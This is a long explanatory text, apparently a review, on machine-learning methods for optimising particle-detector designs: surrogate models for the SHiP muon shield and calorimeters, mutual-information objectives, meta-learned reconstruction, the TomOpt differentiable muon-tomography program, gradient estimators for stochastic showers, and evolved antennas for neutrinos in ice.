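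A program can estimate slopes from ordinary simulations by making one parameter slightly larger, then slightly smaller, and comparing the scores. This takes two simulations per parameter, or 84 for a single step with the SHiP shield, and random noise easily hides the difference between the scores. In the calorimeter example, the errors with the scintillator 0.1 millimetres thicker and 0.1 millimetres thinner differ by 0.04 points. If each simulated error is uncertain by 0.1 points, the difference is uncertain by 0.14, more than three times the effect.

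Software can calculate a neural network's slopes with little extra computation. The network consists of additions, multiplications and smooth functions, so the software can work backwards from the output and find the slopes for all the inputs in one pass. This is *backpropagation*, the same calculation used to train the network.

Geant4 does not normally supply a gradient, partly because it makes random choices. If the random numbers stay the same, making a layer slightly thicker usually changes none of these choices, but occasionally it reverses one. The slope of a single run misses these reversals, although they account for much of the real effect of the added thickness.

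The boundaries between materials cause a second problem, which *Exploring the Boundaries of Differentiable Radiation Transport and Detector Simulation* analyses. At each step, Geant4 moves the particle to its next interaction or to the nearest boundary, whichever is closer. When the boundary is closer, shifting it by Δb changes the step length by Δb/cos β, where β is the angle between the particle's path and the perpendicular to the surface. For a particle nearly parallel to the surface, at β = 89°, a shift of 0.1 millimetres changes the step by 5.7 millimetres. A few such particles can outweigh all the others in the computed gradient. Some physicists have modified the simulation to obtain usable gradients, but with a surrogate they can leave Geant4 unchanged.

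### Learning the neighbourhood of one design

Shirobokov, Kagan and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Optimization with Local Generative Surrogates*, trained a new surrogate for each small region that the search passed through. Their method repeats six steps:

1. Draw a set of designs from a small neighbourhood of the current one.
2. Send particles through each of these designs in the full simulation.
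3. Add any earlier simulations of designs that lie in the same neighbourhood.
4. Train a generative network on the results. Its inputs are a design, an incoming particle and some random numbers, and its output is one possible outcome. The random numbers allow identical particles to end up in different places, as they do in Geant4.
5. Freeze the network, generate many outcomes for the current design, average their scores and use backpropagation to calculate the slope for each design parameter.
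6. Move the design one step in the direction that improves the score, then start again.

One network for the whole range of designs would have needed far too many simulations. A local network only has to show roughly which way to change the design, so Shirobokov and colleagues stopped training it while it was still improving. They checked its gradients on an artificial problem with ten parameters, where they could calculate the true gradients. The errors in the network's gradients averaged close to zero throughout the search.

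If every parameter matters, the surrogate method needs about as many new designs per step as there are parameters, which is no better than estimating the slopes by direct simulation. It needs fewer when only a few combinations of parameters affect the score. In an artificial problem with 100 parameters and ten such combinations, it converged faster than all the other methods tested. Bayesian optimisation often failed to converge on problems of this kind, but it was the fastest method with only two parameters.

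The search can diverge if the neighbourhood is too large or too small, and Shirobokov and colleagues chose the size by trying several values. The parameters must be continuous, so the program can change the width of a magnet but can't add another magnet.

For the SHiP shield, the surrogate generated the positions where muons arrived behind the magnets. As in the Bayesian searches, the objective added a penalty for each muon that reached the sensitive region. The search called the simulator about 5,000 times, roughly as often as an earlier Bayesian search.

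| | Bayesian optimisation | Local surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Objective (lower is better) | about 3,000 | about 2,200 |
| Length | 35.44 m | 33.39 m |
| Weight | 1,270 tonnes | 1,050 tonnes |

The new shield is 6% shorter and 17% lighter, and its muon penalty is about a quarter lower. Shirobokov and colleagues calculated the penalties with muons they had not used in the search, so the improvement is not specific to the sample used in the search. The two searches may have had slightly different goals, as the published Bayesian objective also penalised weight and the 2020 formula counts only muons. This hardly matters, because the new shield does better on both weight and muons.

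The competing design was itself a product of machine optimisation. It weighed almost the same as the 1,280-tonne optimum that Lantwin reported in 2018, which was already a quarter lighter than the specialists' design. But the comparison used a simplified geometry. The shield that the SHiP collaboration described in 2021 still weighed about 1,400 tonnes, so the better optimum evidently did not become the working design straight away.

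Researchers have since used the shield to test other methods. *Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024) used the same six magnets and 42 parameters, and *Global Optimisation of Black-Box Functions with Generative Models in the Wasserstein Space* mentions a search space with 22 parameters.

### A calorimeter with a choice of materials

*End-to-End Detector Optimization with Diffusion models* (Schmidt, Kota and colleagues, 2025) describes a surrogate that imitates the simulation and the reconstruction together. It generates only the energy that the reconstruction would report for a particle, so it doesn't have to reproduce the signals from a large calorimeter's huge number of readout channels. The surrogate is a diffusion model, a kind of network also used in many image generators. The network learns to predict random noise that has been added to training examples. To generate a new example, it starts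 from pure noise and removes it in stages.

The test detector alternated three absorber layers with three scintillator layers, each 50 centimetres square. Twelve design parameters set the thickness and material of every layer. The absorbers could be lead or iron, and the scintillators could be lead tungstate, a dense and expensive crystal, or polystyrene, a cheap plastic. The number and order of the layers stayed fixed, so this is parameter tuning with a small element of layout search.

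Gradient descent needs smooth changes, but no material lies halfway between a crystal and a plastic. Schmidt and colleagues therefore had the program adjust a probability for each material. Every simulated detector had definite materials, and the surrogate interpolated between them. If a layer had a 70% probability of being lead tungstate and a 30% probability of being polystyrene, the program calculated its cost as 70% of the crystal's price plus 30% of the plastic's. The search could then gradually shift the probability towards one material.

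The objective was the average of

(E_rec − E_true)² / (E_true + 1)

where E_rec is the reconstructed energy and E_true the true energy, both in GeV. An error of 2 GeV adds 1 to the sum for a 3 GeV particle but only 0.25 for a 15 GeV one. Since a calorimeter's squared error typically grows in proportion to the energy, the division stops the most energetic particles from dominating the score.

Without limits on length or cost, the best detector would have been a single block of lead tungstate. Schmidt and colleagues limited the length to 200 centimetres and the cost to €200,000, enough for 80 centimetres of lead tungstate. Each centimetre of depth cost €2,500 in lead tungstate and one cent in polystyrene. The length limit was stricter than the cost limit, with a penalty of 10 for a detector one centimetre too long and only 0.01 for one 10% over budget.

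In each round, the program simulated 20 designs with 400 particles each, half photons and half pions, at energies between 1 and 20 GeV. A neural network reconstructed the energies, and the surrogate was trained on the results. The starting design had a thick absorber at the front, which stopped most particles before they reached a scintillator. Over 220 rounds, the program removed most of this absorber and enlarged the scintillators. At first it used lead tungstate for all three scintillators. When the design reached the budget limit, the program changed the last one to polystyrene and put a large iron absorber in front of it.

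The finished design makes physical sense. Photons and pions that shower early deposit their energy in the crystal at the front, while the iron and plastic at the back catch the longer pion showers. The energy error fell during the search, but Schmidt and colleagues compared the result only with the program's own poor starting point, not with a specialist baseline. They say they aimed to recover familiar calorimeter principles, not to find a new design. The study is good evidence that a surrogate can handle materials, cost and length together, but it provides no evidence that a surrogate can produce a better design than calorimeter specialists.

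### Scoring a detector by the information it keeps

Since an energy error depends partly on the reconstruction software, one alternative is to ask how much the raw signals reveal about the particle, whatever software later reads them. The measure for this is *mutual information*:

I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here Y is the true energy and X the detector's signals. The *entropy* H(Y) measures the uncertainty about the energy before anyone looks at the signals, and H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Their difference is the uncertainty the detector removes.

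Suppose a particle has an energy of 10, 20, 30 or 40 GeV, all equally likely. Two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the energy, so H(Y) is 2 bits. A detector that identifies every energy correctly leaves no uncertainty, so it provides 2 bits of mutual information. One that only separates the two lower energies from the two higher ones leaves two possible energies, so it provides 1 bit. If it puts the particle in the wrong pair 10% of the time, it provides only about 0.53 bits.

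Consistent mistakes do not reduce mutual information. A detector that always shows 40 for a 10 GeV particle and 10 for a 40 GeV particle, and gets the others right, still provides 2 bits, since software can swap the labels back. Mutual information also doesn't depend on the size of a mistake, which can be a drawback for a team that needs good energy resolution. A detector that can't distinguish 10 from 40 or 20 from 30 provides 1 bit, the same as one that only separates the lower half from the upper half. But the best estimates from the detector that separates the halves are 15 and 35 GeV, which are always off by 5 GeV, while the other detector's best estimate is always 25 GeV, with a typical error of 11 GeV.

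Real signals are continuous and come from several layers, so nobody can simply count the possibilities. Woźniak, Mulligan and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Optimal Detector Design with Mutual Information Surrogates*, estimated mutual information with a neural network T. The network receives a true energy together with a set of signals. In some cases the two belong to the same particle, and in others the program has shuffled them. The estimate is the largest value that training can reach for

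average of T over real pairs − log(average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

If the signals carry no information about the energy, real and shuffled pairs look alike and the best possible value is zero. The more clearly the signals depend on the energy, the better the network can tell real pairs from shuffled ones, and the higher the value.

Woźniak and colleagues used this objective to tune the thickness of each layer in a calorimeter with one, two or three pairs of lead and lead tungstate layers. They then repeated the search with an ordinary energy-error objective. All layers started at 1 centimetre, and their total thickness could not exceed 25 centimetres. Each simulated design received 700 photons with energies between 1 and 20 GeV.

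The two searches needed different surrogates. For the energy error, the network generated an error for each photon. Mutual information is a single number for the whole set of photons, so a simpler network could predict it directly from the thicknesses. Estimating mutual information takes more data, however, and that search simulated 117 designs per round, compared with 30 in the energy-error search. In preliminary tests, 50 designs gave similar results.

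Both searches removed nearly all the lead and increased the total crystal thickness to more than 20 centimetres. The mutual-information search thickened all the crystals, while the energy-error search thickened mainly the first. This difference has little physical meaning, because neighbouring crystals without lead between them form almost one continuous block. When the photon energies extended to 100 GeV, both searches kept some lead, and the mutual-information search put most of the crystal in the second layer.

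Woźniak and colleagues conclude from this agreement that the established energy-based methods already work close to the optimum. The test is too limited to support that conclusion, because the study ignored the cost of the crystal, and almost any sensible objective would favour a thick block of it for measuring photons. The 25-centimetre limit also roughly matches the depth of the crystals in CMS, so both searches arrived at a design similar to a known detector. A tight budget, or a requirement that the detector also identify particles, would make a harder test of whether the two objectives agree.

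Woźniak and colleagues describe mutual information as independent of the task, but people still have to choose Y and the energies to simulate. A second goal is easy to add in principle, since Y can include the particle's type as well as its energy, but it is harder to decide how much each goal should count. Woźniak and colleagues leave that decision to future work.

### Outside the training data

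A surrogate can be accurate near the designs it was trained on and badly wrong elsewhere. Suppose a detector's true error is (t − 3)² + 1, where t is the thickness of a layer in centimetres, so the best thickness is 3. A surrogate trained only on layers of about 1 centimetre may fit the straight line 5 − 4(t − 1). At 1.5 centimetres it predicts an error of 3, close to the true 3.25. At 4 centimetres it predicts −7, an impossible value, when the true error is 2. The line also still slopes downward there, so a program following it would thicken a layer that is already too thick. If the program instead stops at 1.5 centimetres, simulates new designs and fits a new line, the slope becomes −3. As it repeats these steps, the slope approaches zero near 3 centimetres.

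The search for the SHiP shield trained a new surrogate after every step. Schmidt and colleagues allowed several steps with each surrogate, as long as the design stayed inside a trusted region. In the simplest case, their program divides each parameter's change by the spread of the simulated designs in that parameter, squares the results and adds them up. If the sum reaches 0.8, the program stops and retrains the surrogate. A single thickness with a spread of 1 centimetre can therefore change by up to 0.89 centimetres, but six such thicknesses changing equally can each change by only 0.37 centimetres. For the next round, the program extends the sampling region in the direction of the last move.

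A detector with few parameters may not need this procedure. *Automatic optimisation of a Parallel-Plate Avalanche Counter with Optical Readout* (2025) describes a surrogate model of a gas detector, trained on a grid of Geant4 simulations covering the parameter space. The program then followed this one network's gradient. Such a grid would be infeasible for the SHiP shield, which has 42 parameters.

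Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Surrogate for Detector Simulation and Design with Diffusion Models*, tried to combine wide coverage with local accuracy. They studied a calorimeter for a possible muon collider, where decaying muons would flood the detector with unwanted particles. Their diffusion model generated maps of the energy photons deposit, for different photon energies and cell sizes. They trained it on 100,000 simulated photons in lead fluoride cells of five sizes, from 1 × 1 × 5 to 5 × 5 × 15 centimetres. Its errors in the total energy and width of the showers were below 2% for one of these sizes at photon energies of 70 and 100 GeV.

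Nguyen and colleagues then tested a cell of 2.5 × 2.5 × 6 centimetres. This size lies between those in the training data, yet the model consistently underestimated the energy along the depth of the shower. They retrained a small set of additional weights with 10,000 simulated photons in the new cell and left the original network unchanged. The average shower shapes then matched Geant4 closely, but the errors for individual showers remained large. The error in total energy fell from 0.71 to 0.57 of the average energy at 100 GeV, but only from 0.84 to 0.79 at 10 GeV.

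The study compared the surrogate's gradients with slopes from repeated Geant4 simulations, which is the more important test for design work. Retraining made the gradients smoother and brought their size closer to the Geant4 values, but at low and high photon energies some still had the wrong sign. A program that followed one of these gradients would make the detector worse while the surrogate's score improved. Nguyen and colleagues call the gradient predictions preliminary. The study did not optimise a detector, but they plan to use the model in a full design search later.

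Retraining a surrogate from scratch can also discard too much. Woźniak and colleagues compared surrogates that kept their weights between rounds with surrogates that started afresh. With fresh starts, the energy-error search found no solution for the three-layer calorimeter, and the mutual-information search stopped improving while the crystal in a single-layer calorimeter was still less than 10 centimetres thick. When the surrogates kept their weights, both searches still worked with only 50 photons per design, and the energy-error search worked with five for a single-layer calorimeter. The local surrogates for SHiP had not needed to keep their weights. Woźniak and colleagues suggest that the SHiP search was more stable because it used a fixed scoring formula, whereas their energy-error search also had to retrain the reconstruction network. Both approaches need new simulations around each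 new design.

### Reusing simulations between designs

Reconstruction networks offer a similar saving. Dorigo and colleagues write a detector's loss as f(h, s), where h is the hardware and s is the software. The fair score for a piece of hardware is its loss with the software that suits it best, which is the minimum of f(h, s) over all s. In practice, a program has to train a new reconstruction network for every candidate design, as Kelleher and Vossen did for their steel and scintillator calorimeter, and each network needs its own simulated particles.

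Borisyak, Gladin and Ustyuzhanin (2026), in *Meta-Learning Accelerates Detector Design Optimization*, replaced these separate networks with a single one that takes the design as an additional input. *Meta-learning* means learning from a family of related tasks, and here each candidate design is one task. Each search reuses the network and the simulated particles from one candidate to the next, but nothing carries over to a different kind of detector. The network does not replace Geant4, and an ordinary Bayesian search still chooses the designs.

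The main test was a tracker for SHiP, made of thin gas-filled tubes called straws. It has two measuring stations in front of a magnet and two behind it. The search tuned five design parameters: the positions of the four stations and the angle at which some of the straws tilt. A simpler version tuned only the angle. The network had to reconstruct the momenta of a pair of particles, and the point where their parent had decayed, from the straws the pair had crossed. Every signal came with the position of its straw, so the same network could use events from any candidate design.

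For each candidate, the program kept adding simulated events until the network's errors on training events and on new events differed by no more than a set amount. Borisyak and colleagues then compared how many events each training method needed.

| Training method | Events per design, five parameters | Events per design, angle only |
|---|---|---|
| New network for each design | 324,000 | 318,000 |
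| Previous network, events from the current design only | 361,000 | 343,000 |
| Meta-learning, with events from all designs so far | 158,000 | 166,000 |
| Meta-learning without the earlier events | 332,000 | 327,000 |

Meta-learning roughly halved the number of simulations. The saving came from training on the earlier events, and it disappeared when the network still received the design as an input but could not train on those events (last row of the table). Passing on the old network without its events took slightly more simulations than a fresh start, possibly because networks that train for a long time adapt less easily to new data.

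The search's total budget of about 2.1 million events was enough, with five parameters, for about 13 designs with meta-learning and six with a new network each time. The meta-learning search found good trackers sooner, but the other searches had narrowed the gap by the end. Meta-learning therefore mainly saves computing time, and the study does not show that the final tracker is better than the one SHiP's specialists had planned. The saving also depends on the task. In a test outside physics, designing a biochemical experiment, meta-learning needed 23% fewer simulations than training a new network each time and 10% fewer than carrying over the previous network.

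Borisyak and colleagues used a simplified simulation of the tracker so they could repeat each search many times. They had checked it against SHiP's full Geant4 software, which takes two to three seconds per event on one processor core. They estimate that at that speed, simulating the events for one five-parameter design would take 88 to 132 core-hours with meta-learning and 180 to 270 with a new network.

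## Making the simulation itself differentiable: muon tomography and after, 2021 to 2026

A surrogate supplies gradients by imitating a simulation that has none. Physicists can also write the simulation, the reconstruction that follows and the final score so that software can differentiate them directly. The MODE collaboration (Machine-learning Optimized Design of Experiments) proposed this for particle detectors in 2021. Its first working program, TomOpt, designs scanners that use muons from cosmic rays to examine the inside of closed containers. These scanners suit the method because they measure one particle at a time, whereas a calorimeter shower contains many particles and its gradients are much harder to calculate.

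### One calculation from the particle to the price

Physicists tend to repeat what worked in earlier detectors, such as placing trackers in front of calorimeters and spacing a calorimeter's plates evenly. Dorigo, Giammanco and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the End-to-End Optimization of Particle Physics Instruments with Differentiable Programming*, question whether these habits still give the best hardware as neural networks take over more of the reconstruction. They propose to treat everything from the particle source to the final measurement as one calculation:

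1. A source produces particles x.
2. A detector with design parameters θ turns them into signals z.
3. The reconstruction R turns the signals into particle types, paths and energies.
4. The analysis A reduces these to the result that the experiment needs.
5. The loss L combines the quality of that result with the detector's cost c(θ).

The search looks for the θ with the lowest average loss over n simulated cases:

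(1/n) Σ L[A(R(zᵢ)), c(θ)]

*Automatic differentiation* computes the gradient. The software has a built-in derivative for every elementary operation, such as a multiplication or a sine, and combines these derivatives by the chain rule. For example, if a wider gap between two panels lowers the error in a muon's angle, and a lower error lowers the loss, multiplying those two slopes gives the slope of the loss with respect to the gap. The software can work forwards, which takes one run for each design parameter, or backwards from the loss (backpropagation), which uses a lot of memory because the computer must store the intermediate steps. Engineers who simulate air flow have used automatic differentiation this way for about two decades.

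For a scanner that looks for smuggled material, Dorigo, Giammanco and colleagues suggest the loss

L = [1 + exp(k(c − c₀))] × Σ u(Z) w₅₀(Z)

Here c₀ is the budget, and k sets how strongly the loss penalizes overspending. For each element of atomic number Z, w₅₀ is the hidden mass that the scanner would detect half the time at an agreed false-alarm rate, and u is the importance of finding that element. The cost bracket has the same form as the weight bracket in SHiP's loss.

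One limit of the plan was that a gradient search can settle in a local minimum, a design that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. The group also doubted that anyone yet had the resources or skills to optimise a detector as large as ATLAS or CMS this way, and proposed starting with smaller instruments. In the June talk *A Second AI Revolution for Fundamental Science*, Dorigo (2026) describes the end goal as helping people design experiments.

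### What a deflected muon reveals

Cosmic rays produce muons high in the atmosphere. *Optimization of a cosmic muon tomography scanner for cargo border control inspection* (Zaher, Lay and colleagues, 2025) gives a rate of about 170 muons per square metre per second at sea level. Because muons can pass through thick rock, engineers used them in 1955 to measure the rock above a tunnel in an Australian mine, and physicists later used them to search the Egyptian pyramids for hidden chambers. Those projects counted the muons that got through. Muon scattering tomography, which dates from 2003, measures how much each muon is deflected.

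A muon passing through matter receives many small deflections from atomic nuclei. For a muon of momentum p close to the speed of light, the typical total angle, in radians, is

θ₀ = (13.6 MeV / pc) × √(x/X₀)

where x is the thickness of the material and X₀ its *radiation length*, which is short for dense materials made of heavy elements. In 10 centimetres of steel (X₀ = 1.8 centimetres), a muon of 4 GeV/c typically turns by 8 milliradians, or 8 millimetres sideways for every metre it then travels. In the same thickness of slag (X₀ = 8.2 centimetres) it turns by 3.8 milliradians, and in air by only 0.06.

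A scanner has a stack of sensor panels above the object and another below it. Each stack gives a straight track, and software extends the two tracks into the object and finds where they pass closest to each other. The muon scatters all along its path, but the usual method treats this *point of closest approach* as the place where the whole deflection happened. Many such points together still form a rough picture of the dense regions.

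The spacing of the panels strongly affects how precisely they measure a muon's deflection. Four panels placed 1 centimetre apart, each locating a muon to 0.1 millimetres, measure its direction to about 4.5 milliradians. The deflection is the difference between two such directions, so its error is about 6.3 milliradians, nearly as large as the deflection in 10 centimetres of steel. At a spacing of 10 centimetres the error falls to 0.63 milliradians, but more of the muons that arrive at a slant miss the outer panels.

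### How TomOpt works

*TOMOPT* (Strong, Lagrange and colleagues, 2023) describes the program, which two people began in April 2021. *Progress in End-to-End Optimization of Detectors for Fundamental Physics with Differentiable Programming*, a 2023 MODE report, explains that the collaboration chose muon scanners because their detectors and analysis are easier to manage than the LHC's, and the results are still useful.

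The user fixes the number of panels and their precision, efficiency and price per square metre. TomOpt then adjusts each panel's position in three directions, its length and its width. It can't add or remove panels, so this is parameter tuning. Programs that choose the number of components need other methods, such as reinforcement learning.

For each scan, TomOpt draws muons with realistic energies and directions from a published formula. It moves them through the object in steps of about a centimetre and deflects them at each step by a random angle whose typical size is calculated from the material's radiation length. These random deflections do not interfere with the gradient because they happen inside the object, which the search does not alter.

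The panel edges do cause a problem, because a muon either hits a panel or misses it. Widening a panel slightly would usually change nothing for a given muon, so the program would have no useful gradient for adjusting the width. TomOpt therefore blurs the edges during the search. It treats every muon as hitting every panel, but gives each hit a weight in each of the panel's two directions, which falls smoothly from 1 at the panel's centre towards 0 outside it. The program multiplies the hit's efficiency by both weights and divides the position error in each direction by that direction's weight. If the weights are 0.2 and 1, an efficiency of 90% becomes 18%, and an error of 0.1 millimetres becomes 0.5 in the first direction. Widening the panel now improves this hit a little, so the program can calculate a useful gradient. TomOpt restores the sharp edges for the final tests.

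The program fits the tracks, giving poor hits little weight, and finds the points of closest approach and their uncertainties. If the task is to map materials, TomOpt then divides the object into small cubes and runs the scattering formula in reverse to estimate each cube's radiation length. The estimates tend to be too low because the method assigns all of each muon's scattering to a single point.

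Strong and colleagues tested TomOpt on a simpler task, measuring the level of molten steel in a furnace ladle, the vessel that carries it from the furnace to the moulds. Slag hides the surface from cameras, and industry needs the level to within a few centimetres. The average height of the closest-approach points rises with the level, so the program takes a weighted average of their heights and converts it to a level with a linear formula.

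The loss for this task is the *spread over range*. The program scans each fill level several times, averages the spread of the repeated predictions, and divides that by the spread of the average predictions across levels. If repeated scans differ by 3 centimetres and the averages for different levels by 20, the loss is 0.15. Without the division, a detector that always gave the same answer would have no spread and would score perfectly. Strong and colleagues avoided the usual squared error because small leftover biases in the predicted levels can make the search unstable.

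TomOpt can account for cost by adding a penalty that rises quickly once the detector exceeds a target budget, or by fixing the budget and optimizing each panel's share of it. With a fixed budget, making one panel larger makes others smaller, and the designer doesn't have to decide how much money a centimetre of accuracy is worth.

### One update, with numbers

The update rule is the ordinary one for gradient descent:

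new value = old value − learning rate × slope of the loss

Suppose that two panels above an object are d = 5 centimetres apart and each locates a muon to 0.1 millimetres. The error in the muon's angle is 14.1/d milliradians, or 2.8, and widening the gap reduces it by 14.1/d² = 0.57 milliradians per centimetre. If the loss falls by 0.01 for each milliradian of improvement, better angles change the loss by −0.0057 per centimetre. A wider gap also misses some slanted muons, which adds, say, 0.0017 per centimetre. The total slope is −0.0040 per centimetre, so widening the gap slightly would lower the loss.

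With a learning rate of 250, the gap grows by 250 × 0.0040 = 1 centimetre, to 6 centimetres. TomOpt would then scan the object again with new muons. At 6 centimetres, the benefit of widening has shrunk to 0.0039 while the penalty is still 0.0017, so the next step is about 0.56 centimetres. The steps keep shrinking until the two effects cancel, at a gap of about 9.1 centimetres. TomOpt does this for all the panels at once. Strong and colleagues set the learning rates by measuring typical slopes in a few trial rounds and choosing rates that would move a panel by about 1 centimetre per update.

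### The furnace ladle and two human-made detectors

The test detector had four panels above the ladle and four below, each 86.6 centimetres square. Strong and colleagues deliberately began with a bad arrangement, in which the panels sat over a corner of the ladle, only 1 centimetre apart. Each update used 40 scans, five at each of eight fill levels, with 1,000 muons per scan.

The starting detector misjudged the level by 16 centimetres on average. Ten updates, which took about half an hour on a 2018 laptop, cut the error to 2.8 centimetres. The panels had moved towards the middle and spread out vertically. The team then centred them horizontally by hand and ran ten more updates to adjust their heights and the division of the budget, which reduced the error to 2.5 centimetres. In the first stage, the team had also made all the panels in a stack share the same centre, because the search became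 unstable otherwise.

Most of the drop from 16 centimetres reflects the poor starting point. For a fairer test, Strong and colleagues drew up two baseline designs themselves:

| Baseline | Panels above and below the ladle | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two pairs, with 5 cm between the panels of a pair and 25 cm between pairs | The most precise tracks |
| 2 | Four panels with an even 10 cm spacing | A balance between precision and the number of muons caught |

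All three detectors performed similarly, with the optimised one slightly but consistently better. Strong and colleagues plot this advantage but do not give its size in centimetres. The two baselines are sensible, but the program's own developers designed them quickly, and neither is a working design that specialists had refined for a foundry. The optimised detector also had the advantage of being tuned to the same eight fill levels.

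The test used only TomOpt's simplified physics. Muons lose no energy in the steel, the program leaves out the roughly 2% of deflections that are too large to fit a bell curve, and the panels are always horizontal. Strong and colleagues argue that a rough simulation is good enough for design work if it correctly models how the parts of the detector affect one another, because an error that raises every loss equally leaves the gradient unchanged. That is reasonable, but only a comparison of the three detectors in Geant4 would show whether such a small advantage remains.

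They also acknowledge that Bayesian optimisation could probably have handled this problem. They argue for gradients because future detectors may have more than 1,000 design parameters.

### When the loss is too noisy

In a later study, Zaher and colleagues used TomOpt for a cargo scanner similar to one that the EU-funded project SilentBorder is developing. The scanner had to map the materials in a small model lorry filled at random with blocks of iron, beryllium and air and, half the time, a block of uranium. Extreme errors in the estimated radiation lengths, especially for air, made the loss jump from one update to the next. Gradient descent could improve the coverage in simple cases, but because of these jumps the final design could not be considered fully optimised.

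The team kept TomOpt's simulation and replaced gradient descent with Bayesian optimisation, which smooths over noise. It ran 100 trials with each of two methods for inferring the materials. One was the radiation-length estimate, and the other, a clustering method, scored each cube by how tightly the closest-approach points cluster and how large their angles are. With the clustering method, the optimised scanner clearly beat its poor starting arrangement and performed about as well as a baseline that people had laid out by intuition to catch as many muons as possible.

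Gradient descent and the Bayesian search took similar amounts of time, so a differentiable simulation offers little advantage in speed at this size. With the clustering method, the Bayesian search took about 26 minutes, and gradient descent would have taken 38% longer. With the simpler radiation-length estimate, gradient descent took 9 minutes and the Bayesian search took 11.

In their 2026 paper on co-design, Dorigo and colleagues describe a more recent scanner study in which the number of panels on each side can vary from two to four. The study has 18 hardware parameters and six software parameters, and it also uses Bayesian optimisation.

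### When chance makes a choice

In a calorimeter, unlike a muon scanner, the material both causes the shower and measures it, so changing the design changes the random events themselves. Suppose a photon has a 30% chance of turning into an electron and a positron in a certain layer, each extra millimetre of thickness raises that chance by 10 percentage points, and a conversion adds 5 to the score. The average score is 1.5, and it rises by 0.5 per millimetre. But in any single run the score is either 5 or 0, and neither number depends on the thickness. Ordinary automatic differentiation therefore gives a slope of zero for each run, and averaging a million runs still gives zero.

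*Branches of a Tree* (2023), by Michael Kagan and Lukas Heinrich, who is also an author of the *Nature* review, tested two remedies. The first, the *score-function* method, multiplies the result of each run by the relative change in that run's probability. In the example, the probability of a conversion is 30% and rises by 10 percentage points per millimetre, a relative change of 1/3. A run with a conversion therefore contributes 5 × 1/3 = 1.67, and a run without one contributes 0. The average over all runs is 0.5, the correct slope. If the average result, 1.5, is first subtracted from every result, runs with a conversion contribute 1.17 and runs without one contribute 0.21. The average is still 0.5, but the contributions vary less, so fewer runs are needed.

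The second remedy, *stochastic automatic differentiation*, also simulates a version of the event in which one random choice went the other way. It then weights the difference between the two outcomes by how quickly that switch becomes more likely as the design changes.

Kagan and Heinrich compared the methods on a toy shower in which a 25 GeV particle splits in half repeatedly until the pieces fall below 0.5 GeV. The only design parameter was the detector's inner radius, and the objective was for the splittings to happen 2 metres from the centre. The table gives the slope at a radius of 2.5 metres and the spread of single estimates over 5,000 runs. The last column is calculated from that spread.

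| Method | Average slope and spread | Estimates needed for an error of about 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two nearby designs | 2.43 ± 74.85 | 90,000 |
| Score function | 2.76 ± 12.20 | 2,400 |
| Stochastic automatic differentiation | 2.53 ± 6.37 | 650 |
| Score function, average subtracted | 2.47 ± 4.42 | 310 |

In a full search with only two showers per update, the last two methods made steady progress and the first two were too noisy to use. Stochastic automatic differentiation had the smallest spread for a single particle that loses energy without splitting. But a shower has so many branching points that the alternative version soon looks quite unlike the original, and the difference between them becomes noisy. The toy shower had one parameter and none of the detailed physics in Geant4.

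### Differentiating an electron shower

*Exploring the Boundaries of Differentiable Radiation Transport and Detector Simulation*, published in May 2026, reports gradients from a much more realistic simulation. Its program uses the same stepping method as Geant4 and a complete model of how electrons, positrons and photons interact with matter, but it handles only flat layers. The test calorimeter had 50 layers, each with 2.3 millimetres of lead and 5.7 millimetres of liquid argon. One 10 GeV electron can produce about 10,000 further particles in it. In earlier work, physicists had to switch off small-angle scattering and random variations in energy loss because these effects made the gradients too noisy.

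Huge gradients come from particles that travel almost parallel to a boundary, and also from slow particles that turn back towards the front of the calorimeter and can cross the same boundary many times. Only a few per cent of the tracks did this, but they accounted for more than 99% of the total squared derivative. One 1.6 MeV electron or positron bounced near a boundary for 86 steps, and by the end its deposited energy appeared to change by 100 million MeV for every millimetre of lead.

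The remedy is to ignore the worst contributions to the gradient. When a boundary cuts short the step of a particle that is moving backwards, or within about 12 degrees of the surface, the program sets the boundary's effect on the gradient to zero for that step, the rest of the particle's path and any particles it later produces. The simulated shower does not change. This makes the gradients about a million times less erratic but introduces a systematic error.

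The physicists checked the gradients against slopes calculated from pairs of simulations with slightly different settings. For the beam energy, the two agreed within the statistical uncertainty in all 50 layers. For the thickness of the lead, the gradient had the right shape along the depth of the calorimeter, but its peak was about 25% too low. Beyond about layer 35, where little energy arrives and many particles travel sideways or backwards, the estimates became much less certain.

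The gradients were good enough to recover two known values, a shower energy of 10,000 MeV and a lead thickness of 2.3 millimetres. The program was given the energy profile of showers simulated with those values and started its search from 25,000 MeV and 5 millimetres. In 50 runs with different random numbers, it arrived at 9,995 ± 6 MeV and 2.307 ± 0.007 millimetres. This is an impressive result for a simulation on which earlier attempts had failed, but it is not a design improvement, and only the thickness is a property of the detector.

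A biased gradient also does less harm in this test than in most design problems. The loss is the squared difference between two energy profiles, so its slope is zero when the profiles match, even if the program miscalculates how fast they change. Most design problems balance a benefit against a drawback, so the same error would shift the design the search settles on. In the example with two muon panels, underestimating the benefit of a wider gap by 25% would stop the search at 7.9 centimetres instead of 9.1.

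Hadron showers and realistic detector shapes remain unsolved problems for differentiable simulation. Simulating a calorimeter that measures jets requires both, so for now its designers can't get gradients directly from the simulation.

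## Evolving antennas and arranging sensor arrays for particles from space

Press accounts of the *Nature* review, such as Adrien's, list antennas for neutrinos separately from particle detectors. The antennas belong in the comparison because the program can change the shape of the sensing element, whereas in the trackers, calorimeters and muon scanners described so far, it mostly moved or resized sensors whose shape people had already chosen. A genetic algorithm searches for the antenna designs. It needs no gradient and can handle shapes with a varying number of parts.

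### Radio pulses in the ice

Neutrinos carry no electric charge and rarely interact with matter, so they travel straight from their sources but are very hard to detect. Those with energies above about 100 million GeV are also rare. Rolla, Machtay and colleagues (2021), in *Using Evolutionary Algorithms to Design Antennas with Greater Sensitivity*, estimate that an experiment has to monitor around 100 cubic kilometres to detect one a year. Antarctica has that much ice, and radio waves travel far enough through it that sensors don't have to fill the whole volume.

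A neutrino that hits a nucleus in the ice starts a shower of particles. The shower picks up electrons from the ice and loses positrons, so it gains a net negative charge. It emits a cone of radiation, as a fast particle does in a Cherenkov detector. At wavelengths longer than the shower's width, the waves from its charges reinforce one another and produce a short radio pulse called Askaryan radiation.

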